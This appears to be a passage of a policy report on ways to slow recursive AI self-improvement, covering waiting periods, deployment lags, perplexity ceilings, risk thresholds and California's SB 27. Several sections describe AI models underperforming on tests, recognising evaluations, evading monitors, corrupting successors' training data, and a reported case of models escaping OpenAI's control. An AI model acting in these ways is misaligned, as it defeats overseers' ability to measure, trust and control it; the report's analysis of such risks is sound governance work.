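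Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) that no safety incident prompted the decision, and that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along by January. The delay freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems. Unlike the waiting period, which applies to each new model, this postponement covers only one.

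### Longer lags and fixed ceilings

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, which it calls a deployment lag. Under a nine-month lag, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. Another version would restrict models by capability instead of age, allowing any model no more capable than those the company had nine months earlier. A company could then train a new model for research, perhaps a cheaper or safer one.

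A freeze bars any model above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research, however old the model is. The project thinks one country acting alone could sustain a freeze only if that level were fairly high.

All of these rules need a start date for the waiting period, which is hard to set because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and go on adjusting the weights afterwards. If every adjustment restarted the wait, a company could never use a recently repaired model. But if adjustments didn't count, it could register a weak early version and replace it with a strong one when the wait was over.

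*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Under its proposal, the developer would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and file it with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait, because blocking further training would let unused methods pile up and tempt developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

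This design also addresses a weakness in Amodei's wording. If a rule covers only "significantly" more capable models, a company could avoid it by advancing in small steps, none significant on its own. In annawang's version, each new model is compared with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps add up until they trigger another wait.

### How much delay the models predict

Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Model, and the medians are modest.

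| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The 60–90 day estimates assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimates assume that Anthropic keeps to its wait throughout the period of rapid progress. All four figures are medians of wide distributions. The six-week pretraining delay gains only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the modelled effect is slightly too small.

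In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These results are not independent support for Lifland's, since any error in the model affects both. Gould and Bostock say the delay is small because the company continues its research during the wait with its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. They contrast the result with Amodei's earlier hope that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". The estimated delay from a 15% compute cap was about a year.

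### What a lag changes in the growth model

In these estimates the delay is usually longer than the wait, and the growth model from the first section shows why. Let τ (tau) be the length of the wait. At time t, AI researchers run on the software of time t − τ, so research effort is C·S(t−τ) instead of C·S(t), and

dS/dt = k·[C·S(t−τ)]^λ·S(t)^(1−β)

The wait deprives the company of whatever improvement its AI researchers would have gained during the last τ. While τ is short compared with the time S takes to double, this lengthens each doubling by about λ·τ·ln 2. With λ = 0.8, that is 0.55 of the wait, so a 60-day wait adds about 33 days to every doubling. Four doublings would add up to a delay of a little over four months, close to Gould and Bostock's figure. The AI Futures Model is far more detailed, so the match may be a coincidence, but the reasoning explains why the delay depends on how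 much AI still has to improve.

The next table again uses λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3. Compute is constant, and the first doubling would take 12 months if there were no limit. The company may keep using the model it has when the rule begins, but every later improvement has to wait. The freeze is set at the starting level.

| Doubling | Months with no limit | 60-day wait | Nine-month lag | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
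| 1 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 36.3 |
| Total | 34 | 39 | 51 | 125 |

Doublings still get shorter under either lag, but they get longer under the freeze because research effort stops growing. The equation is then the same as for a fixed number of human researchers, and progress slows as the easy ideas run out. With a freeze at a higher level, progress would keep accelerating until AI reached that level and then slow down.

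A lag does rule out infinite growth in a finite time. Multiplying both sides of the equation by β·S(t)^(β−1) gives the speed at which S^β grows:

d(S^β)/dt = β·k·[C·S(t−τ)]^λ

The right side contains compute and the old software level, but not the current one. During any period of length τ, the AI researchers run on software from the previous period, so research effort is finite and already fixed when the period begins. S^β can therefore rise by only a finite amount during that period, and since β is greater than 0, S stays finite too. The same argument applies to every later period.

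Without a lag, the software level in this example would become infinite after 41 months. With a nine-month lag, it would have risen about elevenfold by then. But it would still grow extremely fast afterwards, reaching about 50 times its starting value by month 54, 250 times by month 63, 3,100 times by month 72 and nearly 300,000 times by month 81. Once the software level, S, is large, each nine-month period can raise it to roughly the power λ/β, or 2.67.

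The proof also assumes that the lag delays every improvement that adds to research effort. But a more efficient way to run an old model would let the company immediately run more copies on the same chips. If enough of the gains returned to research this way, the equation could again produce infinite growth. Ord thought infinite growth highly unlikely even without a lag, though, so a waiting period is useful mainly because it makes each generation longer.

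### Compared with a compute cap

A compute cap slows research at once, whereas a lag has little effect until AI does much of the work and improves quickly. In the worked examples, a 15% cap triples the length of every doubling, while the nine-month lag makes the first doubling 25% longer and the fifth 100% longer. The extra time from a lag therefore comes later, when it is more valuable.

The effect of a lag also depends on whether an intelligence explosion happens. If AI progress stays slow, a model from nine months ago is nearly as good as a new one, so the company loses little by following the rule. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept a lag for this reason. A lag also delays when the AIs doing research become able to sabotage that research or give the next model their own goals.

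elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and think it quite possible that this verdict will change. They would ideally combine the two. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

A research cap moves chips towards customers but doesn't affect which model a company's researchers use. Under a nine-month lag, the company could sell a new model for months before its own researchers were allowed to use it. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond in time.

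Amodei's version does not guarantee this, because a company could keep a model private until the wait ended. That could happen, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards against misuse. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton calculates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index between late February and late September 2026. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research.

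The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap between companies' internal models and their public ones to widen. Preparing a model for the public takes staff and training time that a company could use for the next one, and sales of today's models matter less to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first. As progress speeds up, each month of delay also means a larger difference in capability.

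One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that using a model to build its successor is more dangerous, since monitors that cannot stop a user from getting help with a bioweapon are unlikely to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. This is a strong argument against trusting a model more inside the company than outside it. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals didn't gain from the wait. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be "too perverse". For instance, the waiting period would start on release, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

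### How a company could get around the wait

A company under a waiting period might use the new model for AI research and call the work something else. The August proposal requires auditors to review what a model has been doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Anthropic's trial has the same problem, because its exemption for safety and security covers work that often improves capabilities too.

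The company might also run the new model on chips that nobody is watching, so Lifland wants the same audit of compute for a lag as for a cap. An auditor could search the logs that Larsen and Dean designed for any model still in its waiting period. This is a narrower check than a cap requires, since a cap needs an accurate total of all research compute. But a small amount of hidden use can do more damage under a lag, because one good idea from the new model might be worth more than the chips it ran on. A company could also get around the lag by using outside startups or small exempt models, the loopholes that Lifland and colleagues found in SB 27's compute cap.

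### Whether fourteen days is worth having

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's trial hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and no progress took place during the waits, the trial's 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total. Häggström considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic, and the simulations support his view of the second. Research continues during the wait, and Gould and Bostock estimate a delay less than half as long.

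Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it at Anthropic unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks a company can't safely fall far behind. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a lot to give up. The Straits Times also points to investors, who expect the new models that keep a company competitive.

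So the trial adds a few weeks of delay at best, and is easier to defend as a test of how to run a waiting period. Amodei calls it a "first small step" and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Lifland, who wants a much longer period, agrees that rehearsing the method is useful. A company can find out in 14 days whether it can tell which models the rule covers, keep thousands of AI agents from using the wrong one, and separate safety work from capability research. If it published the results, lawmakers would have some evidence about which definitions work before they impose a longer wait on everyone. The trial can't show how a company would behave if the wait were long enough to make it lose its lead.

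## Can a limit be set on capability or risk instead?

A regulator who caps research compute or imposes a waiting period has to guess how much either will slow progress, and better methods can make the guess wrong. Other proposals limit the results of research instead. A capability ceiling stops models at a measured level of ability, and a risk threshold bars developers from training a model or using it internally unless they can show that the danger stays below a set level.

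### A ceiling relative to human ability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on "evolving limits" to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because without them a cautious company falls behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in training its strongest models in September came "at a real competitive cost".

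Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is fair to the text as it stands, since an evolving limit with no number permits anything. But the same rule would restrict companies once they had agreed on a measure and a first value.

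OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text, so he proposes tracking progress in prediction. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

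### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N)·(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of the text, p₂ to the second, and so on. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average is 0.80. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "pretraining loss", because they measure it on the base model, before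 any later training.

OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table shows figures that Pachocki published, with the perplexities they imply.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

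Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate but takes less than five months at the recent one. If the recent rate continues, developers who want a limit at 0.70 have only months to agree on it.

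A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on compute, because better methods do not loosen it. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 reaches the ceiling however few chips its developer used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reaction that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

### Kaplan's reply

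Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and calls loss an excellent research tool. However, a limit based on loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

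| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The historical trends support Kaplan too. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to RL. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then. A regulator watching only perplexity would have missed that acceleration but clearly seen the one in 2026. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws built around the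 scale of pretraining were becoming less effective as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use.

Kaplan also objects that a ceiling on loss would lead companies to put more effort into RL, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. RL rewards outcomes, so it can teach a model to reach them in ways its developer did not intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another of Kaplan's objections, that companies could spend the time under the ceiling looking for better ways to train.

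How much this matters depends on how far RL can go with existing base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further RL on today's base models could produce an AI that can do all of AI research. That AI could probably build still stronger ones under the same perplexity limit. If so, a limit on perplexity alone would slow recursive self-improvement but not stop it.

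### Making a good model look bad

Companies usually have a reason to inflate their benchmark results, but a capability ceiling would give them a reason to make their models look less capable, which is easy to do with perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, but it could still be extremely capable.

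An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder one might go unnoticed. Suppose a company makes its model give one token in a hundred only 1/3,000 of the probability it should. Log-perplexity rises by 0.01 × ln 3,000, or 0.08. A model whose true figure is 0.68 would then score 0.76, the level OpenAI has already passed. The company could undo the change later with a little more training.

Perplexity per token also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, and the one that splits it into 125 has 0.64. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss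 by the number of characters instead. Each company also currently tests on its own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of their curves, not the levels.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, that it does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, that it leaves out progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues consider the comparison problem minor, since a third party could build a shared test set. Auditors could also read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues are less sure what would count as cheating if a company had an ordinary technical reason to stop training its models to predict the next token.

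Like a delay to training runs, a ceiling creates a software overhang. In the growth model, AI researchers held at a fixed level still double the software level in about 16 months. If companies kept to a ceiling for that long while research continued, they would have methods twice as good ready to use when it lifted. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit progress in pretraining methods. They think a perplexity ceiling would do more good than harm even without that limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, but they prefer other ways of pacing.

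### Composite scores

A composite score is measured on the finished model, so it includes any gains from RL. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's underlying ability from its results on many benchmarks, much as an IQ test estimates intelligence from many kinds of question. The AI Futures Project would use such an index to adjust its compute limits, perhaps giving more weight to risky abilities such as AI research.

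The estimates are imprecise, though. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If the ceiling were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model had passed it. The interval is wider than the 5-point average gap that Brinton found between Anthropic's internal and public models. The size of a point also depends on modelling choices, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain as a rise from 140 to 150. And since companies often train models with well-known benchmarks in mind, a high score may partly reflect that training.

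Kaplan would use several measures together, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported figures on this speed-up, and it also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Mowshowitz likewise favours perplexity as one measure among several. A company would find it harder to distort all of them at once, and a model like o3 that got past one would probably be caught by another. But a rule with several measures also has to state what happens when they disagree.

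### A threshold set on risk

Capability is only a proxy for danger, since a very capable model under good control might be safer than a weaker model with no controls. A risk threshold addresses the danger directly, usually through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Amodei proposes a version of this in the same plan as the waiting period. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the model. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the company and check whether its safety practices operate as described. The government could then block a commercial release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government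 would have to follow a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

The power over training and internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Lifland supports this power, arguing that governments would weigh the public interest better than companies do, but expects contested judgement calls under any procedure because the science of risk assessment is immature.

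The AI Futures Project proposed a numerical risk threshold in August. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. In the project's example, moving at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime reduces that chance to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project translates this into an average limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

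Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through all 54 is 0.99^54, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%. The full-speed figure of 75% corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% per company per month.

This works only if the period stays at about 18 months, but the regime is meant to lengthen it. Over 30 months, a steady 1% would bring the total risk to 60%, and the limit would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. A monthly threshold therefore needs to be combined with a cap on total risk. Otherwise companies could stay within the limit every month and still lose most of the safety they had gained by slowing down.

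Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over the hours in a month is about 14,000 times that, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project concedes that the number is enormous, but thinks companies might struggle to meet even this limit because each new model could turn out much more capable than they expected.

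### Why its supporters turned to other rules

In August the project considered a well-run risk threshold the ideal form of pacing. Unlike a constant compute cap, it slows companies most when the danger is greatest. It also rewards precautions other than delay. A company that caught its model trying to corrupt its successor could withdraw the model and fix the problem. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer methods, even if those methods were ten times less efficient.

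By the end of November the group was arguing against relying on such a rule now. Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous development could then continue with official approval.

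Westover also criticises rules that judge each model just before a company uses it. Thieves can take a company's methods and build a dangerous model from them, even if the company never builds one itself. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model before slowing down may not be able to stop in time. It may also avoid tests that could produce bad news.

These objections do not all apply to the August design. It covered a company's whole operation, not just single deployments, so it could in principle count poor security as a risk, although the project warned that the danger from theft would be hard to account for. The lack of a reliable method is a problem for both designs. The project said in August that the rule would need more preparation and competent assessors, and that METR's existing reports gave no numerical estimates of risk. The main change since then is in the project's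 judgement about timing. Westover thinks recent security failures already show that going at full speed is unsafe, so companies should slow down without waiting for a science of risk assessment. As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month deployment lag, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a tight cap on research compute.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that reliable estimates are still a long way off. After weeks of access to internal data, METR found that much of the evidence about the pace of research could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The chance of an AI takeover is much harder to estimate than the pace of research.

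### Hidden abilities and the power to decide

A company could train its model to do badly on tests of AI research, to stay below a ceiling or to make a safety case look stronger. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The auditors could give the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and have AI auditors search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

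A model that held back in tests on its own initiative would be harder to deal with. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68–0.70 range to be more aware of being tested, and today's main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Tests of behaviour would therefore become less reliable at about the level where the first ceiling might be set. A base model has less opportunity to deceive a perplexity test, because the test measures its probabilities directly and is done before the training that turns it into an agent. Safety cases are more vulnerable to this problem, because a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test provides false evidence that it is safe.

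Someone also has to decide when a company may continue. Here a ceiling and a risk threshold are more alike than they seem, because companies could pass OpenAI's limits only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and that demonstration is a safety case. But if experts cannot agree, a company under a ceiling waits, whereas under Amodei's plan the government has to decide that the risk is unacceptable and defend that decision through an administrative process. If the evidence is as weak as Westover thinks, what happens by default when experts disagree could matter more than the level of the threshold.

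A government could also abuse a judgement about risk to punish one company or favour another, and the AI Futures Project points out that nobody could prove the judgement was biased. This would be much harder with a compute cap, because it treats every frontier company alike and a breach is fairly easy to prove. Amodei's process would expose the reasons for a decision, but it would not show whether an assessor who put the risk at 2% instead of 0.5% was honest. A ceiling leaves less room for abuse at first, because the same published test set and fixed number apply to everyone, but abuse becomes easier again when a company asks to exceed it.

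## What do the first bills to limit self-improving AI require?

California lawmakers introduced several bills on self-improving AI on December 7, 2026, the opening day of a new legislative session. The most detailed is SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, by State Senator Josh Becker. It relies mainly on a compute cap and a waiting period, which would apply at first without requiring anyone to judge how capable or dangerous a model is. The bill leaves the cap's percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet say how much it would slow AI progress.

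California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors SB 27 with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Bonta sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to secure and monitor models during testing. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that experimental models escaped OpenAI's control and broke into other organisations' systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks.

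### Who SB 27 covers and what it limits

SB 27 applies to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, explain that this means a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving companies but didn't name them.

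The cap limits the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The wait starts on the day the developer last changed a frontier model's weights. Until the wait ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

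Counting the wait from the last change stops a company from swapping in a stronger version during the wait, but it also delays the use of repaired versions. Under a 60-day wait, a company that fixed a flaw on day 59 would have to wait another 60 days before its researchers could use the repaired version. It would probably keep an unrepaired copy for research instead, which would work against the law's safety aim.

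The parts of the bill would start at different times.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | Compute cap and waiting period |
| July 2027 | Further powers for the Office of Emergency Services |
| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of developers' reports |

The first date, in April, is ambitious. The legislative session begins in earnest only on January 4, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect no earlier than the following January 1, so an April start would require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Lifland and colleagues fear that even April could be too late, given how soon they expect AI to automate AI research.

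### Reports, state powers and penalties

Each covered developer would publish a monthly "frontier visibility report" on what its frontier models can do, how it divides its compute, and how much its employees think AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues expect the reports to account for only a small part of the bill's effect, apart from their use in checking compliance with the limits.

Under SB 27, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, would review and adjust the cap and the wait every quarter. It could also require a minimum share of compute for reducing risk, or limit the rate of progress in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks this could allow absolute limits on capability. If the office set such a limit, it would have to measure capability.

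The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the office could intervene only after certain findings, through a process that could include working with companies on alternatives. The grounds for intervening would be AI advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

Published accounts differ on whether the first limits also depend on action by the office. Lifland and colleagues describe a cap and a wait that begin on April 1, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes limits that the office would be authorised to set. If companies faced no limit until the office made its findings, the delay could use up much of the time the bill is meant to gain.

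The penalties are civil, and only the attorney general could enforce them. A court could order a company to stop and fine it, for each violation and each day, up to $1 million or a percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is blank too. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, or about 0.7% of revenue. A company in a close race might be willing to pay that. If the percentage were 0.01%, the maximum fine for the same violation would be $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year.

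### How a small model could do the barred research

Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27, but their main worry is its exemption for smaller models, which a company could use for research immediately. How soon such a model could match larger, older models whose wait has ended depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose the best of those older models used 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A new model just under the threshold could match it once methods had become ten times as efficient. If the older model used 3×10^26 FLOP, methods would have to become 30 times as efficient. The table shows how long this takes at three made-up rates of improvement.

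| Yearly improvement in methods | To match a model of 10^26 FLOP | To match a model of 3×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 37 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 18 months |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 12 months |

Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably already improving fast enough for a new exempt model to beat the older models allowed after a wait of several months. On these figures, progress would have to be extremely fast for a new exempt model to beat an older one far above the threshold. But a company can build a strong small model more quickly by distilling its newest large one.

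Under a six-month wait, researchers couldn't yet use a model their company had just trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, but they could have it write training data for a smaller one. The early distilled model described in the section on compute caps kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Here, 3% would be 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If generating the data and training the smaller model took three weeks, the company would have a nearly equal research model by then instead of after six months.

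The example is optimistic for the company, because a small model may lose more than 3% of its teacher's ability at a task as difficult as AI research. It also depends on how a court would read the bill. During the wait, the company may not use the large model's output to improve frontier designs or training processes, but it could argue that a model below 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model. The attorney general could reply that the small model exists only to improve frontier models.

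The exemption may also weaken the compute cap if a company can do all its research with exempt models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it. Small companies wouldn't need the exemption, because the $1 billion spending test could exclude them by itself.

### Gaps in coverage, counting and checking

The spending test has a similar gap, because the $1 billion must go to research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research could move $2.1 billion of that to smaller models. Only $900 million would then count, and the company would fall outside the cap entirely. The company might not lose much, since many methods can be developed on small models before being used in large ones.

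A company that remained covered could still make its research share look smaller. SB 27 measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company's chips spend half their time on research, where they run at 40% of their maximum speed, and half on serving customers, where they run at 10%. Research then accounts for 80% of the operations the chips actually perform. If the company instead counts the operations the chips could have performed at full speed, research accounts for only 50%. Lifland and colleagues add that a company with many kinds of chip has more ways to do this, which is unfair to its competitors. Requiring every company to use the same counting method would remove most of the problem.

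It is harder to prevent a developer from outsourcing research to startups, which doesn't count towards its cap. A developer could keep its own research at a cap of 15% of its compute and sell another 20% to startups for research. It would report 15% for research, although 35% of its compute was used for that purpose, some of it to run a model that its own staff could not yet use. The ban on using a new model's output might stop the developer from buying the results directly, but the developer could still learn from a paper that a startup published.

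Independent verification would begin 18 months after the cap and the wait. Until then, Lifland and colleagues point out, the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself. This is a serious flaw for a compute cap, because a company could gain a lead before anyone checked its figures, though whistleblowers and lawsuits might expose some false reports. Becker has said the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

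The legislature could fix the blanks, the exemption and the late start of verification by amending the text. Outsourcing would remain a problem, because SB 27 is designed to let developers keep serving customers.

### The case against SB 27

Some early doubts about SB 27 came from people who support other AI regulation. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, likes a companion bill but worries about capping the share of compute that goes to research.

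A fractional cap affects companies differently depending on their business. A company that already uses most of its chips to serve customers would have to change little. A company with no product, which spends everything on research, would have no other good use for its chips and might have to leave most of them idle. A rich company could also do more research under the cap by buying more chips. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this, but the regulator would have to choose an amount for companies of very different sizes.

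Another objection is that officials might implement the law poorly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz wouldn't have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier for that reason, but accepts the risk and endorses SB 27 now because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. The argument for the bill therefore depends heavily on forecasts. Someone who expects automated research to stall has much less reason to give an emergency office power over the pace of an industry, especially while the bill's main numbers are blank.

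Mowshowitz also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning that large companies are using regulation to hold back smaller rivals. That charge doesn't fit SB 27 well, because the cap and the wait apply only to the largest developers and the outsourcing gap would bring business to startups. A rival that grew past $1 billion in research spending would face the limits too, but under the same rules as the leaders.

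The objection with the most political support is that Congress should set the rules for AI development, because a single national standard would be clearer than separate state laws. Bonta does not expect Congress to pass such a law soon. Mowshowitz thinks asking California to wait for one is no longer credible.

### A moratorium and a companion bill

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 11 is simpler than SB 27. It would temporarily halt the development of self-improving AI. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium. Neither the Focal nor KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports how long the moratorium would last or exactly which work it would forbid.

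The effect of a moratorium would depend on how it defines self-improvement. A ban on research with no human involvement would be easy to evade, while a ban on any AI that helps build its successor would forbid much of the current work at the largest companies. SB 27 doesn't need a definition, because its cap counts all frontier research and its waiting period depends on a model's age. A moratorium could cause a much longer delay than SB 27, but a court would have to decide whether it covers a given project. A temporary moratorium also needs a rule for how it ends, to limit the overhang.

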